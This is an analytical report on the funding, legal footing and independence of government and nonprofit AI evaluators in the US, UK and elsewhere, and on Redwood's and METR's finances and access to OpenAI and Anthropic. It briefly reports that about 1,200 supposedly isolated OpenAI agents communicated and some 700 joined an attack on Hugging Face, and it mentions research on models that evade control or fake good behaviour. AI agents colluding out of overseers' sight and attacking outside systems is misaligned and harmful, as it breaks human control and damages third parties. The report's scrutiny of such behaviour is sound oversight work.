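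This argument supports withholding details better than withholding whole reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes which safeguards were weak without explaining how to defeat them, and the center could write about American models in the same way. Reports on some unreleased models might need to wait until the company has fixed the problem. A temporary pause becomes harder to defend as it lengthens. Five months after the reported halt, the administration had not publicly explained which reports the halt covered or when it would end.

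The center's tests apparently counted for little in the June episode, which is the best argument for a closer connection to the White House. Staff working beside Kratsios and Cairncross could at least explain test results before the next such decision. KEYT reports that much of the industry would like the center to be its natural point of contact with the government. Several departments now share oversight of AI, an arrangement administration officials defend because the technology affects so many industries. Those departments might listen more to a tester with White House support.

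The connection could also bring the center more money, though its allocation had not grown by November. If Kratsios supervised some of the center's senior officials, he would have a more direct reason to ask for more funding, but Congress would still decide whether to provide it.

The argument against also concerns Cairncross and Clayton. Cairncross reportedly helped order the publication halt, and under the October plan he would also supervise three of the center's senior officials. Someone who can already block a report would then have influence over the careers of the people who write it, and they may soften findings without being asked. Clayton's assignment to keep America ahead in AI gives the wider White House operation a reason to prefer good news about American models. The critics in the AP story feared that any muting would be in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel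 Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

Critics also question the judgment of the officials above the center. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that contradictory policies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Events in May and June give that view some support. Commerce announced the testing agreements and then removed the announcement, and companies had direct access to senior officials during the dispute over Anthropic.

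The documented interference concerns who runs the center and what it may release, and none of these accounts describes an altered finding. But altered findings would be hard to detect while the reports stay private, and a company that received a softened result would have little reason to complain. UK AISI may be the best outside check, since it examines many of the same models and has an agreement to share research and testing with the center. It would see a discrepancy only where the two had run similar tests.

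The risk also depends on how the halt works. A blanket pause holds back reports regardless of what they conclude. Case-by-case permission would be more dangerous, because officials could read each assessment first and release only the ones that suited them. The GLM-5.2 report could have been published under either a fixed exemption for certain models or case-by-case approval, and the administration could settle the question by publishing the rule.

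## Are government institutes in other countries better protected?

The United Kingdom's institute, UK AISI, has no more legal protection than the US center. Yet it has kept most of its money and continued publishing under three prime ministers from two parties, and its worst setback came from the US government. The European Union set out its AI Office's role in a regulation, and South Korea has a law that provides for its institute. The institutes of Japan, Canada and Singapore rest on decisions by ministers or officials.

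### From safety to security in Britain

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, put both safety and security in scope. Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute.

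On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

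Kyle's accounts of the change are not quite consistent. In the press release he promised both that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. If so, the institute lost little work, and the exclusions mainly showed outsiders what kind of body it was. Four months later, the US administration dropped algorithmic discrimination from its own center's tasks.

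Safety researchers had more reason to worry about research on AI systems that escape human control, but that research continued. Kyle accepted in his statement to Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves. According to techUK, one of the three parts of the research agenda that followed in May 2025 was alignment and control, meaning ways to keep AI systems safe and under human oversight. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute was studying both the ability of models to evade control and their tendency to misbehave. The institute also belongs to a consortium that is distributing up to £27 million for alignment research.

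The British remit is broader than the American one in two respects. Unlike the US center's, it is not limited to "demonstrable" risks, and Kyle committed the institute to testing models wherever they come from.

### A budget planned to 2030

British ministers also planned the institute's funding further ahead than Congress does for the US center. The Treasury's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. According to DSIT (2025), the department responsible for it, the institute had £66 million in 2025–26 and is due to receive £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

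That is a cut of about 9%, followed by a flat budget. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about 6% less than in 2026–27. Over the same period, DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, and the budget of ARIA, an agency for ambitious long-shot research, was due to more than double. In its table, DSIT describes the institute's money as enough to "maintain current operations", so ministers chose to sustain the institute without expanding it.

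A multi-year funding plan resists cuts because the money continues if nobody acts. Congress must fund the US center again each year, so an opponent can do damage through delay or by changing one line in a very large bill. A British minister who wanted to cut the institute would have to reopen a published figure and defend the change to colleagues. The plan also lets managers hire people and start long projects with some confidence that the money will be there.

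But the plan is a government decision, not a law. Parliament still approves departments' spending every year, and a new prime minister or chancellor can revise the totals. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from work that failed to deliver. The government has since broken up the department, and its fact sheet on the change doesn't mention the institute's budget.

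Transformer puts the British institute's budget at almost six times the US center's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts the center's temporary loan. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British budget of £66 million is $88 million, just under six times the center's $15 million a year with the loan. The Associated Press ratio is consistent with comparing £60 million, or about $80 million, with the center's appropriation alone. The higher ratio is the better guide to lasting commitment because it excludes the loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the center's staff.

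### A prime minister can move it

UK AISI is a directorate, an internal division of a government department, and no statute establishes it. A prime minister can move it easily, as the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, did in July 2026 when he broke up DSIT, the department Sunak had created three years earlier. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The AI Security Institute website still describes the institute as part of DSIT.

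Critics of the breakup worried mostly about disruption. The trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, had urged Burnham to reconsider. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* quotes their warning that the breakup would slow the work of bodies including the institute. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop writes that such reorganizations can cost as much as hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, new computer systems and pay adjustments. She also notes that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments.

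The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, which is roughly what the White House reportedly wants for the US center. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in his own office, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that he chose Ollie Ilott, one of the institute's founding directors, to run it. Ministers may now find test results harder to ignore. But the Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so the department that promotes the technology now supervises the institute that tests it for dangers. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict in the United States.

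### Three directors and no reported dismissals

UK AISI has had three directors since the summer of 2025, nearly as much turnover as at the US center, but the British changes look quite different. Ilott left for a promotion, and the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*, his official biography, lists the institute among his new responsibilities. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his replacement was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a further step toward security and away from safety. Narayan's answer five months later suggests that the safety research continued after the appointment.

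Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and led the founding of the institute. Before that, he had worked for a Conservative education secretary and for Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). A Labour government first hired him as an adviser in March 2026, and he became director that summer under another Labour prime minister. In April 2026, the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the US center because he had once worked for Anthropic.

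The institute has lost one of its links to Downing Street. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce on security. De Zoete and the chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, were still the institute's directors on November 30, when they published an open letter to Burnham.

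### The law that has not arrived

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to put "binding regulation" on the few companies that build the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces how the promise weakened. The government's first King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, committed it only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation, and the speech of May 2026 left out an AI bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that by October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

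Some AI rules may now come through another bill. On October 12 Narayan, by then the AI minister, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Muncaster (2026) notes in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that many details are still open. Incident reports would give the institute more to study, but the plans, as Narayan described them, would not establish the institute in law or let it demand models for testing.

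In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten weaknesses in British oversight of AI, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Public pressure has been much weaker. A May 2025 petition asked the government to make the institute a statutory body with authority to evaluate models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures in an early count and projected a final total of 84, far below the 10,000 needed for a government response.

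### Seventeen days without new American models

The missing power mattered in September 2026. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly also helped stop the US center's publications in June. An unnamed official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners saw the models.

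Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to some American organizations. The White House had only requested this, but Anthropic had good reason to comply because three months earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two of the company's models offline.

The administration had reversed the decision by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that testing had resumed, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access.

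Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at first, because Anthropic was not yet selling it there. It would have helped later, by preventing a British release until the institute had tested the model. A broader law that claimed access to any model, regardless of where its developer was or who could use it, would conflict directly with American export controls, and companies based in the United States would probably obey Washington.

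Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and develop ways to verify what an AI system has done, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The institute can already do some of its work without any company's consent. In one study, it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Such studies cannot replace tests of the newest closed models, which are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities.

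### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, many of which had British help. Few have a firm place in law.

| Body | Legal footing | Who could close it | Changes since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None; part of a department | The prime minister | New name and narrower remit in February 2025; smaller budget from 2026–27; move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 |
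| EU AI Office | A European Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act | The Commission could dissolve the office, but only EU lawmakers could end the duties | Powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026 |
| South Korea's institute | The AI Basic Act permits it | The science minister | A place in law from January 2026 |
| Japan's institute | None of its own; part of a public agency | The government | A national plan in December 2025 to strengthen it |
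| Canada's institute | None; part of the industry department | The cabinet | Same name through 2025 |
| Singapore's institute | None; a university center with a government designation | The government, by withdrawing the designation or the money | Same name through 2025 |

The EU AI Office has the strongest position. The Commission, the EU's executive, created it by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law that summer, gave the Commission the exclusive power to supervise makers of general-purpose AI models and required it to entrust the work to the Office. Unlike UK AISI, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require access to it, including to its source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

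The Act protects the supervision of AI models better than it protects the Office. It defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so a future Commission could rename it, split it up or merge it into another department, much as Burnham did with DSIT. The Commission would still have to supervise the models unless the European Parliament and the member states changed the law, but it would decide how much effort to put in. The Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States, and the Act does not stop it from treating an American company leniently. So far the Commission has tried to enlarge the Office's role. In November 2025 it proposed putting the Office in charge of AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

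South Korea's AI safety institute has limited legal protection. The government opened it in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research center, and a month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with hardly any votes against. The Act lists the institute's tasks but says only that the science minister "may" operate one. A minister could therefore close it without breaking the law, though the published list of tasks would make the decision harder to explain. The institute has remained open since the presidency passed to the other main party in June 2025.

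Japan's AI safety institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The statute governing the agency does not require it to have such an institute. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created a cabinet-level headquarters for AI policy but did not change the institute's legal position.

Canada's institute began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Like UK AISI, it has a multi-year budget but no statute. A bill to regulate powerful AI systems died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. The institute continued after Mark Carney replaced him that March, but both men are Liberals, so it has not yet operated under another party's government.

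Singapore made an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University its AI testing institute in May 2024. If the government lost interest, the university could keep the researchers and continue their other projects. The same party has governed Singapore since independence, so the institute has not faced a change in power.

### The network's new name

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then neither the British nor the American member had "safety" in its name. Britain, whose institute had grown while the American one had not, became the network's coordinator.

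The network is a forum for cooperation with no authority over its members, and any of them can stop taking part. It is useful in practice mainly for joint tests, in which several institutes try the same methods on a model and compare results. Shared tools also help. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. The network could also give some protection against political pressure, because one government's ban on publishing doesn't bind the others. But the members rely on the same few American companies for the most advanced models, and in September a single request from the White House cut off the network's coordinator.

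### Law or party support?

The closest comparison is between the British and American institutes. Governments announced both in November 2023, neither had a statute, and both later came under a government of a different party. Labour treated the British institute as a success worth keeping and hired a former Conservative adviser to run it. The Trump administration associated the American institute with President Biden, and officials later removed a director and stopped it from publishing assessments. Party support explains this difference better than law does, but not completely, because the American institute also survived with its appropriation intact.

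Canada and Japan add little to the comparison because the party that founded each institute stayed in power. The governing party changed in South Korea, but the institute there had both broad support and a law behind it, and the support probably produced the law. No government has yet tried to close an institute that the law required it to keep, so the protection such a law offers is untested.

Law has mattered more for access. The EU can require a company to submit a model because its legislators gave it that power. Agreement among British parties did not let UK AISI do the same in September. Even the EU's power applies only to models on the European market, so it does not cover a model that a company offers only to American customers.

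Party support is also weakest when an institute's findings cause trouble for the government, which is when the institute most needs it. British ministers have so far had little reason to resent UK AISI, because its findings mostly concern foreign companies. A future government could resent the institute if its tests delayed a British company's product or embarrassed a public service that uses AI, and could then close or redirect it without a vote in Parliament.

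## Who pays nonprofit evaluators, and who gives them access?

Nonprofit evaluators are less vulnerable to ministers' decisions than government institutes are, but donors can stop funding them and AI companies can stop cooperating with them. Redwood Research has received most of its money from Coefficient Giving, while METR has many donors.

### Redwood's missing year

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Coefficient Giving in 2011. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It is on track to give about $2 billion in 2026, although roughly half of that is a one-off increase for global health charities. The couple give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures,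 which wants to spend its assets more quickly, according to GiveWell, a charity that recommends health programs to donors.

Coefficient spends a small share of its money on AI safety, but that money makes up a large share of the field's funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of the field's traceable funding. The article elsewhere gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, which cannot be right, so its figures are best treated as rough.

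Redwood has depended on Open Philanthropy more than the field as a whole has. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $9.42 million for Redwood's general support. The total in the newsletter article is about $25 million, which must exclude the most recent grant. Donors gave Redwood about $35 million from 2021 to 2023. If the whole $25 million arrived in those years, Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of Redwood's donations.

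Redwood then reported almost no income for 2024. The table uses the tax filings that ProPublica reproduces.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

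The 2024 figure is most likely due to the timing of grants. American charities usually record an unconditional grant as income in the year the funder promises it, even if the money is meant to last several years. Redwood's 2021 figures fit this pattern, since its income that year was six times its spending. It began 2024 with enough in reserve to cover nearly three years at that year's rate of spending, so it had no urgent need for a new grant. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000 for work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems and on models that fake good behavior, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. This makes it unlikely that Coefficient had lost faith in Redwood.

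The filings also show that Redwood did shrink. Its payroll fell from about $5 million in 2022 to $3.3 million in 2023 and $0.7 million in 2024, and four of the technical staff named in the 2023 filing left that year. Contributions had been falling too. But payroll was only about a quarter of Redwood's spending in 2023, so departures cannot account for the whole drop in spending.

Part of the rest probably came from a reorganization. In 2022 Redwood employed a head of operations for Constellation, a research center where staff from several AI groups share offices. A year later, a related organization was also paying three of Redwood's senior staff. Redwood may have transferred the center and its costs to a separate organization around then. The filings don't name donors or give reasons, so it remains possible that Redwood also cut back because it expected less money.

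Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), was Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and remained a director until November 2023. During those years, a senior figure at the main funder had a vote on Redwood's leadership as well as influence over its funding.

### METR's wider base

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets.

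METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money paid for ways to test whether AI systems can act on their own, while the think tank RAND used a parallel grant to study misuse. METR now lists more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Coefficient is not on the list, although it gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022.

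The list gives no amounts, so one or two of those funders could account for most of METR's budget. METR may also have recorded much of its Audacious money in 2024, which would make its good year partly a matter of timing, as Redwood's bad year was.

METR has become stricter about taking money from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a set of posts, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR has since banned them, including any that an employee directs someone else to make. It still accepts free access to models, which Barnes also listed among its conflicting incentives.

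Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relies mostly on grants and donations but also has paid contracts with companies. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists contracts with Google and the British government. Such contracts make a group less dependent on foundations, but they also mean it takes money from a company whose models it measures.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field's largest sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had started the FTX Future Fund that February to pay for work on long-term risks, including those from AI. By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Its staff resigned as the exchange failed and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honor many of its promises.

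*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that AI safety lost roughly $32 million a year in funding. By the article's figures, Coefficient, the field's biggest funder, has given an average of about $37 million a year in AI safety grants since 2017. The field therefore lost a funder almost as large as Coefficient within days.

Grantees also faced claims for money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some payments the company made before it failed, to repay creditors. Gifts are an obvious target because the company got nothing in return. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers asked a court to help them get records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, concerning $6.5 million it had received in 2022. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to pay the estate about $27 million.

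One of the affected groups was the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. After FTX's bankruptcy, the center said it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. Open Philanthropy gave the center $1.5 million that year, more than the FTX grant. But each group that turned to Open Philanthropy after FTX failed made the field more dependent on a single funder.

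Nobody was trying to silence these groups, but the episode shows that a donor's own troubles can do as much damage as a hostile official. The damage can also come faster, since a legislature usually gives some warning before it cuts a budget.

### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose an evaluator spends $12 million a year, gets 80% of it from one funder and keeps $9 million in reserve. If that funder leaves, the evaluator loses $9.6 million a year, or $800,000 a month, and its reserve covers the loss for about eleven months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

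| Case | Yearly gap | Reserve lasts about |
|---|---|---|
| The main funder, giving 80%, leaves | $9.6 million | 11 months |
| The same, and the evaluator at once cuts spending to $9 million | $6.6 million | 16 months |
| The same as the top row, but the evaluator must also repay $4 million of past grants | $9.6 million | 6 months |
| The main funder gave only 40% | $4.8 million | 22 months |

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, who described six-month grant cycles with no contact while he waited. Coefficient turned down his request for $1 million. At that pace, an evaluator with eleven months of money has time for one rejection, and its staff will probably start looking for other jobs before the second answer comes. The bottom row suggests that halving the main funder's share helps more than immediately cutting spending by a quarter,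 and it doesn't require dismissing anyone.

With no income, METR's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about eight months of spending at that year's rate. Redwood's would have covered more than two years, mainly because Redwood had become so small.

### Money from AI companies' shareholders

Much more money may be coming, mostly from the companies that evaluators examine. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for charity. According to TNW, giving away 10% a year would come to about $37 billion annually, and the total could be close to $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and the donors also gave faster. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth.

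Smith says Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will probably be the two main channels for this money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because the individual Anthropic donors will each decide separately. He also denied that Coefficient was becoming an "Anthropic Foundation".

The estimates depended on the companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so on November 19, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below their offer price within a week, then recovered to about 45% above it by December 4, according to Fortune.

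TNW argues that spending on independent scrutiny of AI will now rise and fall with AI share prices. If the shares crashed, evaluators would lose income just when TNW thinks the case for their work would be stronger. This is partly right, since a donor whose wealth has halved will usually give less. But a foundation that sells its shares early no longer depends on the price, and an evaluator that has already received a multi-year grant is safe until the money runs out. If evaluators and other AI safety groups received 1% of $37 billion, they would get $370 million a year, more than Coefficient is estimated to have given the field since 2017. Even after a severe fall in prices, they might have more than they have now.

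It is harder to separate the donors' motives from the companies than to separate their money. Someone who still holds Anthropic shares would lose money if a grantee's report frightened investors, and critics already accuse evaluators of bias on these grounds. Evaluators' income was also linked to AI companies before the new wealth. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which develops leading AI models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic and observes its board meetings, is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices.

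METR's rule will keep out part of the new money. An Anthropic engineer cannot donate to METR or tell a foundation to do so. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the engineer gives to a pooled fund, such as one that already supports METR, and the fund's managers choose METR themselves. METR's wording of the rule for donors covers employees but doesn't mention investors or former employees who still hold shares. These gaps mattered little when few such people were rich. METR will now have to either close them and give up a growing share of the field's money, or explain why the remaining ties are harmless.

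### Six days at OpenAI

The clearest example of access by consent is the investigation that METR and Redwood carried out after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI asked for the analysis, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. They planned to spend two days in its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment, so their own donors in effect paid for their time. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they needed to search a huge volume of records. They estimated that they used about $400,000 worth, or about 5% of what METR spent in 2024.

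The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged their behavior. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, whether its own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate, whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, or how the behavior had arisen in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI confined the work to July 7–13, when many of the key events took place. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly all the evidence came from those seven days. OpenAI has said that related behavior began in May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13.

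OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, and had to ask for each set of data.

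Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially. At first they had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. OpenAI could have stopped after two days without breaking its original agreement, but the public would then have received a weaker report.

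OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the final text, and it removed some details about how the main model had been trained and used. It suggested other changes, and the investigators altered some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed all this and stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

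### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR has had deeper access at Anthropic and reached more critical findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Companies can punish such findings by ending access, but Anthropic gave METR more access.

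METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive it (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive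 had praised the idea, but the company had announced no comparable plan by October 19, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The announced terms give METR considerable freedom. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) describes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report that quotes Anthropic's announcement.

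METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

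Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, while its October announcement limited redactions to narrow categories. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The next assessment will show whether more evidence is published under the narrower terms.

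METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see, for example, that Anthropic's scores on one index of ability have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. But they have to trust METR's judgment of the private evidence, much of which METR acknowledges had several plausible interpretations.

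On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report had not conceded this. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. The timing still suggests the review had some effect.

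### Can nonprofits replace a public institute that does not publish?

Nonprofit evaluators can replace part of the government's testing. METR and Redwood published a detailed account of an American company's agents eleven weeks after the reported halt to the US center's model assessments, and METR's assessment of Anthropic followed in November. The White House could not have stopped either report by instructing staff. Redacted reports are also more useful than none, since METR could still tell the public that Anthropic was speeding up and by roughly how much.

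However, the nonprofits mostly study a different danger from the center. METR focuses on loss of control, while the center also tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, working with agencies that hold secret knowledge about them. SecureBio can examine some of the biological risks, but a private group cannot easily judge how close a model's answers come to classified weapons research, and it could not safely publish everything it learned.

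Nonprofit evaluators' coverage is uneven because companies choose whether to give them access. Only four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Microsoft and xAI, which have agreements with the US government's AI testing center, were not among them. Government institutes that can't legally require access also depend on companies' consent, but a company may find it harder to refuse a government than a charity.

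The nonprofits are also short of people. METR lists about 25 technical staff, so a six-person team at one company could take up almost a quarter of them. METR would have to grow considerably to send teams that size to four companies. The outside experts come from a small circle. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the OpenAI investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, is now on METR's staff page. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also took part, was on Redwood's board until August 2024, so a company that invites both METR and Redwood does not get two entirely separate opinions.

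*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners home. Still, Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no check at all. METR's May review publicly criticized Anthropic, and ending METR's access afterwards would have done some harm to the company's reputation. The size of that harm is uncertain, and it would be smallest for a company that had never promised access.

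Coefficient's chief executive, Berger, told Smith that donors should build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people donors had trained. He also said that the public institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. Donors can help by paying researchers well, but this may also draw researchers away from the institutes.

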